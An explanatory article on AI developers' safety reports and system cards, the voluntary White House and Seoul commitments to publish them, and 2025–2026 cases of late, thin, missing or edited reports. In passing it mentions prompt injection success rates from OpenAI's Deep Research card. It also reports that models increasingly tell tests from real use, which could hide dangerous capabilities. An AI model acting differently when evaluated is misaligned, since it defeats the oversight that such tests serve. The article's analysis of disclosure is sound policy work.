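# Missing and withdrawn AI safety reports, and the case for mandatory disclosure

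## Safety reports and the promises to publish them, 2019–2024

A safety report describes how the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model tested it for dangers and what the developer found. Large developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually publish one when they release a major model. They began doing this voluntarily, and in 2023 and 2024 they promised the governments of the United States, Britain and South Korea to report publicly on their models. In 2025 some reports came late and others never appeared. Legislators in California and New York then turned parts of these promises into law, as the European Union was already doing.

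Developers use several names for safety reports. A model card is a short document on a model's uses, test results and limits. A system card is longer, covers the model together with its safeguards, and usually includes tests for dangerous capabilities. These reports describe a particular model, whereas a safety framework is a standing policy that commits a developer in advance to which risks it will test for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. Most of the argument concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time, though California's law defines them more exactly, based on computing power.

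### What a system card contains

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a language model released on 22 September 2026, is a fairly typical long safety report. It starts with the model's capabilities, reporting gains over the previous model, Claude Opus 5, in coding, mathematics, scientific reasoning and multi-step professional work.

The tests for dangerous capabilities come next, and follow Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company separates chemical and biological capabilities into two levels, CB-1 for making known kinds of weapons and CB-2 for making new ones. It treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic explains that the model differed only modestly from an earlier one, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still had several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in that model because they limit how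 far it can substitute for scarce human experts.

The report gives the release decision alongside the finding. Anthropic deploys Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models. For cyberattacks, it chose a temporarily wider margin against jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) while it works on its filters' false alarms. Most of the value of such a document is that an outsider can follow the reasoning from test to threshold to safeguard and say where it looks weak.

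Some of the results are unflattering. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, without the extra safeguards used in production, it refused malicious security requests least often of the models compared. In longer conversations, it did worse than Opus 5 on surveillance and influence operations.

The remaining component is testing by third-party evaluators, which are bodies outside the company that test a model or check the developer's claims about it. Anthropic writes that external tests were consistent with its conclusion about how far Opus 5.5 can do AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation. It also has a section on internal deployment, which is OpenAI's use of the model inside the company.

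### From a two-page record to a long report

Safety reports began as much shorter documents. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that every released machine-learning model come with a record of one or two pages. They worried that companies put systems into use and outsiders discovered the faults afterwards. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

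The proposed card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. Its main requirement is to report results by group and by combinations of groups, because a good average can hide bad results for some people. Mitchell and colleagues provided two example cards, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments.

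"Model Cards for Model Reporting" left developers a good deal of discretion. It said that the section on model details should not force anyone to reveal proprietary training techniques, and it accepted that information on training data might be impossible to provide. Its template has a field for the version of the model but none for the version of the card. This omission hardly matters for a two-page card about a smile detector, but it matters more for a report of a hundred pages or more that the developer corrects after release.

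Model cards spread widely, but coverage stayed patchy. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 cards and found that having one had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) reported 1.7 million models on the hosting site Hugging Face by mid-2025, with incomplete documentation for over half the repositories.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues credit Meta with formalising the system card. The argument was that risk arises from the combination of model, data and product, so a document about the model alone leaves out too much. For example, a chatbot with a filter poses different risks from the same model without one. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic came to usually publish such cards with their large releases.

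No standard followed, though. According to Sidhpurwala and colleagues, by 2025 Google preferred model cards, Microsoft wrote "Transparency Notes", and Meta had used the name "system card" for 22 explanations of systems such as those that rank posts on Facebook and Instagram. A document's title is therefore a poor guide to whether it contains a test for anything dangerous.

### The White House and Seoul promises

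On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to voluntary commitments on AI (Davis Wright Tremaine, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, 2023). The official text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In the sixth commitment, the companies promise to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should include safety evaluations, significant limits on performance, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

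In September the White House announced a second group of signatories in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The White House's September text, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), contains the same promise about reports.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed on 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea. Sixteen organisations initially agreed to them, including Mistral AI of France, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu.ai of China. The full text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is mostly about safety frameworks. Each signatory was to publish one before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework was to set thresholds for intolerable risk and commit the signatory not to develop or deploy a model whose risk it could not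 keep below them.

Only one clause covers reports on individual models. The signatories affirm a list of "current best practices", one of which is to report publicly on capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. This wording nearly matches the heading of the sixth White House commitment, but the later text is weaker on reports because it omits the companies' earlier promise of a report for each significant release and the list of what each report should contain.

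| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Which releases count | "Significant" public releases of models more powerful overall than the current frontier | Models that match or exceed the most advanced; no promise of a report for each release |
| By what date | None given | None for reports; frameworks due before the summit in France |
| In what detail | Four kinds of content; dangerous-capability results only so far as disclosure is responsible | Capabilities, limitations and uses; exceptions for added risk and for sensitive commercial information |
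| How long the document stays up | No provision | No provision |
| Who checks | No one named | No one named; companies explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" |

The scope of the White House text is ambiguous. It covers models "more powerful than any currently released models", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. If "currently" means July 2023, the text covers almost every large model since then, but if it means the day of release, it covers only a model more powerful than everything already on the market. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release. The narrower reading would therefore not have required a report for Opus 5, though Anthropic published a system card anyway. A company that wanted to skip a report could have adopted that reading, and nobody had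 the authority to overrule it. On either reading, the reporting promise excludes models that a company uses only internally.

Under the White House text, companies are to make sure their products are safe before releasing them to the public and to publish their test results, but the text does not specify when to publish them.

The exceptions also let the company judge what to withhold. Under the Seoul text, a signatory may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or divulge commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". It should still share more with trusted actors such as its home government, "as appropriate". Such a clause is defensible, since a full account of a bioweapons test could help someone build a weapon. But a reader who finds a gap in a report cannot tell whether the company was limiting risk or protecting commercial secrets.

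The Seoul text has one provision on later changes, under which a signatory will explain in public updates any change in its approach to safety. The provision does not cover changes to the wording of a report the company has already published.

The Seoul commitments named no one to check compliance, so only outsiders did. In December 2024 the Brennan Center (2025), a policy institute at New York University, emailed Amazon for a statement on its progress, as part of a study of all the signatories. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, also tracks safety frameworks. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. The list includes ten of the original sixteen Seoul signatories. The six missing are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute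 and Zhipu.ai, though some of them may have published documents that METR does not count.

The White House called its commitments "only a first step" and wrote that new laws and enforcement would have to follow. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* similarly said that many details remained undecided and that it was unclear how much force the commitments would have without legislation.

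### Five ways a report can fail its reader

A developer may never publish a safety report, publish it late, publish one with too little detail to be useful, edit it without notice, or remove it. These are separate complaints, though people often conflate them. Each needs its own evidence, and each has innocent explanations to rule out first.

To show that a report never appeared, one needs the model's release date and a dated search of the places where the developer normally publishes. The search has to allow for documents under other names. OpenAI covered GPT-5.2 in an *Update to GPT-5 System Card* in December 2025, and wrote there that its approach to safeguards was largely the one it had described in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Someone looking for a free-standing GPT-5.2 card might conclude that there was none. (Someone who finds the update needs the two older cards as well.)

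Whether a report was late depends on when the public could first use the model and when it could first read the report. If the developer promised a report without setting a deadline, "late" can only mean "after the release". Some reports give both dates. OpenAI dated its GPT-6 Astra card 3 September 2026 and announced in the opening line that it was releasing the model that day. The cover of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives only "February 2026", which is too imprecise to show a gap of a few days. A copy that an outside archive saved on a known date is better evidence than a date the developer printed.

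Page counts can identify only the most obviously thin reports. For Gemini 4 Argon, Google published a 14-page model card and a separate 217-page safety and security report. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomed the length but found the longer document frustrating because he often could not tell what its scores meant. He also accused Google of switching between measures so that the new model won every comparison. He quotes the model card's statement that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", which includes neither the threshold nor the result.

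Even a clear score can mislead. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Critics who call a safety report thin therefore need to check whether it states which tests the developer ran, which safeguards were on, the results, the thresholds used to judge them, and whether the model seemed to detect that it was being tested. Reasonable people will disagree about how much detail is enough.

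Readers can detect an unannounced edit only by comparing two copies. Anthropic revised its Opus 4.6 card several times in the month of release, and a later edition of the *System Card* (2026) opens with a dated changelog. Most entries are trivial, such as a benchmark score corrected from 70.7% to 70.6%. One records that Anthropic narrowed a commitment about "all future models" above a certain capability by adding the word "frontier". Anthropic says the new wording matches what it had originally promised in an earlier card. Because it logged the change, readers can check that explanation against the earlier card.

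Software can detect that a safety report has changed, but a person still has to read both versions to find out whether the change matters. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if any part of the file changes. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that archives company policies, recorded different hashes for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card on 7 and 9 September 2026. The difference was in a list of recent publications displayed beside the card, and ConductAtlas found that OpenAI had not added or removed any sentences.

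A claim that a document was removed needs the most evidence: an archived copy showing that it was once public, a later dated check showing that it is gone from its address, and a search for a new address. A dead link alone shows very little, because websites get reorganised. The official text of the White House commitments, for example, is now on an archive of the Biden administration's website. OpenAI also reproduced the commitments in full on its own site, in *Moving AI governance forward*, so the wording would be recoverable without that archive.

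## Models released without their safety reports, 2025

Between February and July 2025, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) released models whose safety reports came late, looked thin or did not appear. All four companies had signed the Seoul commitments, and all except xAI had also signed the White House commitments. Some of their explanations were more consistent with these commitments than others.

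### Deep Research

On 2 February 2025, OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. It can spend 5 to 30 minutes searching the web before it writes a report for the user. OpenAI offered it immediately to Pro subscribers and wrote that cheaper plans would get it later (*Introducing deep research*, 2025). It ran on a version of o3, which OpenAI had not yet released separately.

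OpenAI published the system card for Deep Research on 25 February, 23 days after the product launched. That day it also began extending Deep Research to its $20-a-month Plus plan, as the blogger Willison (2025) noted. Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month, had been using it since the launch.

OpenAI wrote in its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) that it had completed rigorous safety testing and governance reviews before the Pro launch, and that it then took time for more human probing and automated testing of selected risks "before broadening the release". The additional testing is a good reason for Plus users to have waited for the product, but it does not explain why Pro users had to wait for an account of tests that OpenAI had already run.

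The card reported that OpenAI's internal safety group rated the model a medium risk in all four categories the company then tracked: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. No earlier OpenAI model had reached medium in cybersecurity, and the company's policy did not allow the release of a model rated above medium. The card also covered prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page for the agent to follow. One kind of attack using images worked in 5 of 27 trials before OpenAI added protections and in 1 of 38 afterwards. Knowing that a small risk remained might have helped anyone who let the agent read unfamiliar websites in those 23 days.

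### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 with "Experimental" in its name. But in the announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, the chief technology officer of Google's AI division, DeepMind, called it "our most intelligent AI model" and claimed the best results on a wide range of benchmarks (Kavukcuoglu, 2025). Developers could use it through Google AI Studio, and paying subscribers could select it in the Gemini app.

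Google released its new model without a safety report. When the magazine Fortune asked why, a spokesperson replied on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later there was still no report, and *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described the release as an apparent violation of Google's promises. Google had also not answered Fortune's question about whether it had given the model to the British or American government's testing institute.

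Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. The card has seven pages and a cover. One page compares benchmark scores with competitors', but the only safety results are five percentage changes from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, violations of safety policy in text fell by 3.6%. The card does not give the older model's rate, so readers cannot tell how often the new one violated the policy. Google listed red-teaming among its activities but gave no results, and it said the results on dangerous capabilities would appear in another report, "coming soon".

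*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that any suggestion the company had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". The spokesperson said a fuller technical report would follow once the final version was generally available. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the model card "meager". He suggested that Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, or might have adopted a policy of withholding results until all its users had the model.

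Google published the dangerous-capability results by 9 May at the latest, 45 days after the release. They appear in an edition of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) with that date. Google's safety framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm without added protections, and sets lower alert thresholds as an early warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels, but it reached an alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on protections. On the company's main set of cybersecurity challenges, the March model solved 6 of 8 easy ones, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones.

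The May edition also suggests an explanation that Bankston had not considered. Google wrote that its tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Google considers its alert thresholds low enough that, if one model stays below them, the company can assume that models built before the next round of tests will stay below the critical levels. Under this system, Google could release a model based on its predecessor's results and test the new one on a regular schedule.

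It is unclear whether Google did so here. In April it wrote that its evaluations, including tests under its safety framework, took place "prior to release". In May it removed that phrase and described the framework tests separately. The change may only be tidier drafting, but it leaves Bankston's suspicion unresolved. Google could have settled the question by giving the date of each test.

### Llama 4 and GPT-4.1

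Meta did publish a model card for Llama 4, but Nolan and Kahn reported that by 9 April 2025 critics were objecting that it was short and lacked detail. Kahn and Nolan judged it similar in length and detail to the card Google published a week later. Their articles include no explanation from Meta.

The White House promise sets no minimum length for a report, so a card doesn't break it just by being short. The promise does list four things a report should contain: safety evaluations, limits on performance, results from adversarial testing, and a discussion of fairness and bias. Google's April card includes some of the first two and omits the others.

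OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 by 17 April and told reporters that it would not publish a safety report for it because it was "not a frontier model". According to Kahn and Nolan, OpenAI reasoned that its o3 and o4-mini models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. OpenAI published a safety report for those two models when it released them on 16 April.

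OpenAI promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than its earlier model GPT-4o. The company's tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, all below the level at which it would have considered the model unsafe to release. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could know whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level.

### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. On 17 July Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that the company had published no system card and had not answered questions about whether one existed or would appear. Earlier versions of Grok had also come without public results from safety tests. If xAI published a card after that date, Grok 4 belongs with the late reports and not with the missing ones.

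Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, denied that the company had done no testing. He wrote that it had run "dangerous capability evals" on the model, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, an xAI competitor, called xAI's conduct "reckless" and asked which tests it had run and whether it had done them properly. Any reader of a safety report would want answers to those questions.

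Users soon found odd behaviour in Grok 4. It sometimes searched for Musk's views before giving an opinion on a political subject. When asked for its surname, it searched the internet and picked up a meme in which an earlier version had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI publicly explained both faults, changed the model's instructions and posted the changes online. This disclosure was useful, but it came after the public had discovered the problems, a pattern that Mitchell and colleagues had hoped model cards would end.

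### Testing the reasons against the promises

The table lists the five cases. It gives a number of days only for Deep Research and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the dates for Llama 4, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 are those of press reports that show whether a safety report was out on that day.

| Model | Released | First safety report | Length | Delay | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025, to Pro users | 25 February 2025 | More than 11 pages | 23 days | More testing before a wider release |
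| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025, as "Experimental" | 16 April 2025 | 7 pages and a cover | 22 days; at most 45 for dangerous-capability results | Report "forthcoming"; full report after general availability |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | By 9 April 2025 | By 9 April 2025 | Similar to Google's | None reported | None reported |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | By 17 April 2025 | None planned | No report | No report | "Not a frontier model" |
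| Grok 4 (xAI) | By 17 July 2025 | None by 17 July 2025 | No report | Still open on 17 July 2025 | No reply to questions |

The White House text makes no exception for experimental or limited releases. It covers significant public releases, and both Deep Research and Gemini 2.5 Pro were open to anyone who paid for the right subscription. Google did not tell Fortune that the experimental label was its reason for releasing the model without a report, but it did tie the fuller report to general availability. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* dates general availability to 17 June, 84 days after the first release.

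The changes Google made to Gemini 2.5 Pro were evidently not much of an obstacle to reporting on it. Google had put out a revised version by early May, and it then covered both versions in a single card, with separate columns of results and a repeat of some of the cybersecurity tests. There is still some case for waiting, because a report on an unfinished model goes out of date quickly.

Calling a report "forthcoming" is harder to fault on the wording of the commitments, because neither set gives a deadline for reports. Google also kept its word, publishing the model card 14 days after the spokesperson's statement and the dangerous-capability results some weeks later. But a promise without a date can excuse almost any delay, and a customer who decides in the first week whether to build a product on the model cannot use a report published in the fourth week.

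Google could not easily argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell outside the scope of the White House text. Even if the text covers only models that beat everything already on the market, Kavukcuoglu's own claims for the model put it in scope, or very nearly so. Nolan and Kahn thought it was "almost certainly" in scope. They also cited a 2023 G7 code of conduct, under which Google had promised to report publicly on its systems' capabilities and limitations.

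OpenAI was the only company to say it owed no report at all, and the factual premise of its argument about GPT-4.1 looks sound. The May edition of Google's card compares o3 with GPT-4.1, mostly using figures that OpenAI reported, and o3 scores higher on all six benchmarks where both have a score. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, o3 got 20.3% and GPT-4.1 got 5.4%.

Whether the conclusion follows depends on how one reads the White House text. GPT-4.1 is in scope if the baseline is July 2023, but not if it is the day of release. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out another version, in which the companies that signed in September 2023 agreed to a scope based on each company's own most advanced model. OpenAI picked the baseline itself when it released GPT-4.1 in April 2025.

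The rationale for OpenAI's reading is sensible. If a company has tested its strongest model and found the risks acceptable, a weaker model from the same company is probably acceptable too, and a second long report would add little. This reasoning fails if the weaker model is better at a particular dangerous task or has weaker safeguards. Bankston made a related point about Google's plan to issue one full report per model family, since versions adapted for a special purpose can behave quite differently from the original model. A short document showing that GPT-4.1 scored below o3 on the dangerous-capability tests would have addressed this concern with little extra work.

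A more basic problem with using rank to decide who reports is that a model can fall behind the frontier as the best models improve, yet remain just as able to help someone make a weapon. A definition based on rank therefore exempts increasingly capable models over time, and a company with several product lines can exempt a model in one by releasing a stronger model in another.

xAI's silence is the hardest to square with a promise, even though xAI had promised less than the others. The Seoul text allows a signatory to withhold sensitive details, but the exception does not stretch naturally to a whole report, or to the question of whether a report exists. Hendrycks's statement makes this worse, if anything. If xAI had the results, it could at least have published a summary.

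### Protests and a parliamentary letter

Critics mostly blamed competition. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that companies felt growing pressure to be first, and that nobody would accept a car or plane whose maker planned to look into safety after the sale. The new Trump administration had also signalled lighter regulation, and Vice President JD Vance had urged governments at the Paris summit in February to put growth ahead of safety. Bankston concluded that if companies kept failing to keep their voluntary promises, lawmakers would have to impose binding requirements.

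The most organised response came in Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. PauseAI, a campaign group, protested at the company's London office and called the demonstration its biggest yet (*The Google DeepMind Protest*, 2025). On 29 August 2025, PauseAI published an open letter from parliamentarians to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports 60 signatories, while the page for PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63 parliamentarians from more than ten parties, along with four civil society organisations.

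The signatories accused Google DeepMind of violating its AI safety commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Lord Browne of Ladyton warned of a dangerous race if leading companies treated such commitments as optional. Baroness Kidron wanted to know when the tests took place and who conducted them.

By then Google had been publishing dangerous-capability results for more than three months, so the complaint was about lateness and outside testing rather than a missing report. The Seoul text gives the signatories little support on lateness. Their case is stronger on outside testing, because Google had promised in that text to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments took part in assessing risks. In the May edition of its card, Google disclosed that external testers had examined the model for CBRN risks, but reported only its own internal results on them. The disclosure might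 satisfy a lenient reading of the promise, but it does not include the names Kidron asked for.

British politicians seem to have targeted Google because they could hope to influence it, rather than because it had published the least. xAI had published much less by mid-July. Neither the letter nor the commitments it cited had legal force.

### How the White House signatories scored

The five cases could be exceptions in a generally good record. The best check on that for the period just before them comes from Wang and colleagues, who scored all 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments (Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024). Their paper appeared in August 2025 but used only information available by 31 December 2024, so it covers none of the five releases. It also omits xAI, which never signed.

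The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the wording of the official text. A company scored a point if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. For indicators about a particular model, the researchers looked only at the company's flagship.

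The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80.0% and Google at 76.7%. Meta scored 66.7%, and Apple came last at 13.3%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed in September 2023.

On public reporting the average was 64%, which sounds respectable. It looks less so once one separates the seven indicators.

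| What the company was to report | Companies with the point, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | 16 |
| Inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Limitations | 12 |
| Appropriate uses | 12 |
| Effects on society, such as bias | 7 |
| Safety evaluations | 5 |
| Results of adversarial testing | 5 |

Every company described what its model could do, which also helps sell the model. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got the point for safety evaluations. Amazon did not get the point for adversarial testing because it described its methods but not the results, as Google did in its Gemini model card the following April.

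The equal weighting also hides differences between companies. OpenAI and Meta both scored 71% on public reporting, but OpenAI missed the points for limitations and appropriate uses, while Meta missed those for societal effects and adversarial testing. That difference would matter to a reader worried about dangerous models.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a zero means their search found no adequate public evidence, and that a company may have done the work without publishing it. They add that companies often remove documents from their websites or bury them several layers deep. This makes the scores less reliable for some commitments, such as the one on securing model weights (the files that make up a trained model), where secrecy can be justified. It matters much less for public reporting, the one commitment under which companies had promised to publish, because a lack of public evidence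 nearly amounts to a failure to meet that commitment.

The paper also gives two different averages for the security of model weights, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. They differ because the paper gives Palantir, a data-analysis company, a zero in one place and full marks in another. This does not affect the figures for public reporting.

The rubric's more serious limit for the events of 2025 is that it does not measure timing. A report published 23 days late earns the same point as one published on the day of release, provided it is public when the scoring ends. And since the researchers scored only flagship models, OpenAI would have lost no points on these indicators by declining to report on GPT-4.1, as long as it had a good report for o3. OpenAI had the highest score in the study, and a repeat a few months later might have given it the same score despite its late report for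 Deep Research and the lack of one for GPT-4.1.

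## Published safety documents that were edited or removed, 2025–2026

There is no confirmed case of a major AI developer taking down a complete safety report after publishing it, though an obscure one could have disappeared unnoticed because nobody keeps a full catalogue of these reports. Since early 2025, journalists and campaigners have found smaller changes at AI companies. OpenAI deleted a sentence from a system card. Anthropic removed a list of promises from its website and dropped a promise from its safety framework. The clearest example of a whole page disappearing comes from the US government.

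### A deleted sentence about GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and its system card on 27 February 2025. A copy of the card saved that day shows the original wording. At the start of the section on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI (2025) wrote that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model, but it is OpenAI's largest LLM" (large language model), and that it scored below o1, o3-mini and Deep Research on most of the company's tests for these capabilities.

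OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* originally said that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, but OpenAI deleted the statement within a few hours. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, reported that it did so "for reasons unclear". *GPT-4.5*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, reported that the card was public before the launch announcement and that the updated card in the announcement lacked the line. It also pointed readers to the original card. Neither article reports what, if anything, replaced the sentence, and neither includes an explanation from OpenAI. The card's web page still had no notice of the edit in June 2026.

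No public evidence establishes why OpenAI deleted the line, but the reason may have been innocent. "Frontier" can refer to a model's size or its performance, and GPT-4.5 was ahead on size but not on performance. Interconnects found the line contradictory because GPT-4.5 was the largest model the public had ever been able to test, and concluded that it was a frontier model. OpenAI may have agreed that the line was confusing. It may also have disliked telling customers on launch day that a model available only on its $200-a-month plan was behind the frontier.

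The edit does not seem to have changed the safety findings. The original card rated GPT-4.5 a medium risk for CBRN threats and persuasion and a low risk for cybersecurity and model autonomy, and OpenAI's web page had the same four ratings in June 2026.

The deletion still matters because a company's duty to report could depend on the word "frontier". In February, OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as "not a frontier model" but published a full safety report on it. Seven weeks later, it gave the same description as its reason for publishing no safety report on GPT-4.1. Someone who had only the revised GPT-4.5 card could not have pointed out the inconsistency.

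### Anthropic's list of commitments

On 27 February 2025 Anthropic (2025) launched its Transparency Hub, a section of its website on how it manages risks. About a week later the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, said that Anthropic had deleted the July 2023 White House commitments from its website. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) covered the discovery on 6 March.

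Anthropic removed, without replacing, text that set out pledges such as testing AI systems internally and externally before release and investing in cybersecurity. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, responded that Anthropic still intended to honour its voluntary commitments.

Anthropic restored the commitments within six months. The hub's edition of 28 August 2025 lists them fourth among eight sets of voluntary commitments but does not explain the earlier removal (Anthropic, 2025).

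The commitments came from the Biden administration and disappeared soon after Donald Trump took office, which gave reason to suspect a political motive. But Anthropic had also just reorganised its transparency pages, and companies often lose material when they do that. Clark's reply and the later restoration are equally consistent with an accident and with Anthropic changing its mind after criticism.

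Other copies of the text were online, but for a time readers lost Anthropic's own public acknowledgement that the commitments still bound it. This loss matters because little else holds the company to a voluntary promise.

Even after the restoration, Anthropic tied its system cards to the G7 code of conduct and two sets of commitments from Seoul in the hub's section on public reporting. That section did not mention the White House commitments, although they are more specific about such reports.

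### The promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter safeguards than the last. In the first edition, from September 2023, the company defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Such a promise is useful because the company decides what the next level requires before it has a valuable model waiting for release.

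In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, compared Anthropic's 2023 promise to define ASL-4 with the 14 May 2025 edition of its safety policy and reported that the company had still not publicly defined it.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated". In October 2024 the company had redefined the levels as increasingly strict sets of safeguards, and it no longer had to define each level in advance. After the article came out, Anthropic added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this but replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests meant to show that a model was nearing a threshold, and that these were still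 absent.

Anthropic disclosed the change on its own website, but in a place where few people would look. The company kept past editions of the policy there, with descriptions of the major changes, and linked to a redline, a copy that marks the words added and deleted. The redline discussed the removal of the ASL-4 promise, but the main version history did not mention it. Obsolete clarified this point only after publication, which suggests it was easy to miss.

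It is debatable whether Anthropic broke the promise. One reader of the article pointed out that the company had called the new protections "precautionary and provisional" and had not determined that Opus 4 definitively passed the ASL-3 threshold. On that reading, Anthropic had not yet "reached" ASL-3. By then, the promise had also been out of the policy for seven months.

Obsolete's underlying objection is harder to answer. A company commits in advance to limit what it can do later, when keeping the commitment has become difficult. If it can drop the commitment shortly before then, the commitment was never much of a limit. The spokesperson disputed that the policy could "be updated at any time", and explained that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, which the board approves in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as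 independent. This procedure may well prevent careless changes, but it does not ensure that the public hears about the changes that are approved.

Anthropic was more open about a much larger retreat in February 2026, when version 3.0 of the policy dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety requirements. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, publicly explained the decision. Gallagher quotes him in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* as saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", meaning that the company had a reason not to find its models dangerous.

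Gallagher took the rewrite as evidence that companies will weaken rules they write for themselves. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, is less critical. It describes an initial reaction that was "rather negative", mainly because of the lost pause commitment, and a more favourable view after closer study. GovAI noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, and it valued the new list of safety goals and the new regular reports on overall risk. Because Anthropic had announced the change, Gallagher and GovAI could argue about whether it was a good idea without first having to establish that it had happened.

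### Documents that the US government removed or withheld

On 5 May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would hand over new models before releasing them to the public, so that government scientists could test them for security flaws. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was responsible for the tests. The announcement was gone by the afternoon of 11 May, when Reuters found an error message at its address. The link later redirected to CAISI's website.

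The department gave no reason for the removal, and spokespeople for the department and the White House did not immediately respond to Reuters. It is unclear whether the page returned. According to The Optic Pulse's *US Government Quietly Removes Announcement of AI Vetting Deals* (2026), the text survives in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. The Optic Pulse is a small blog and not a strong source, but anyone can check this claim.

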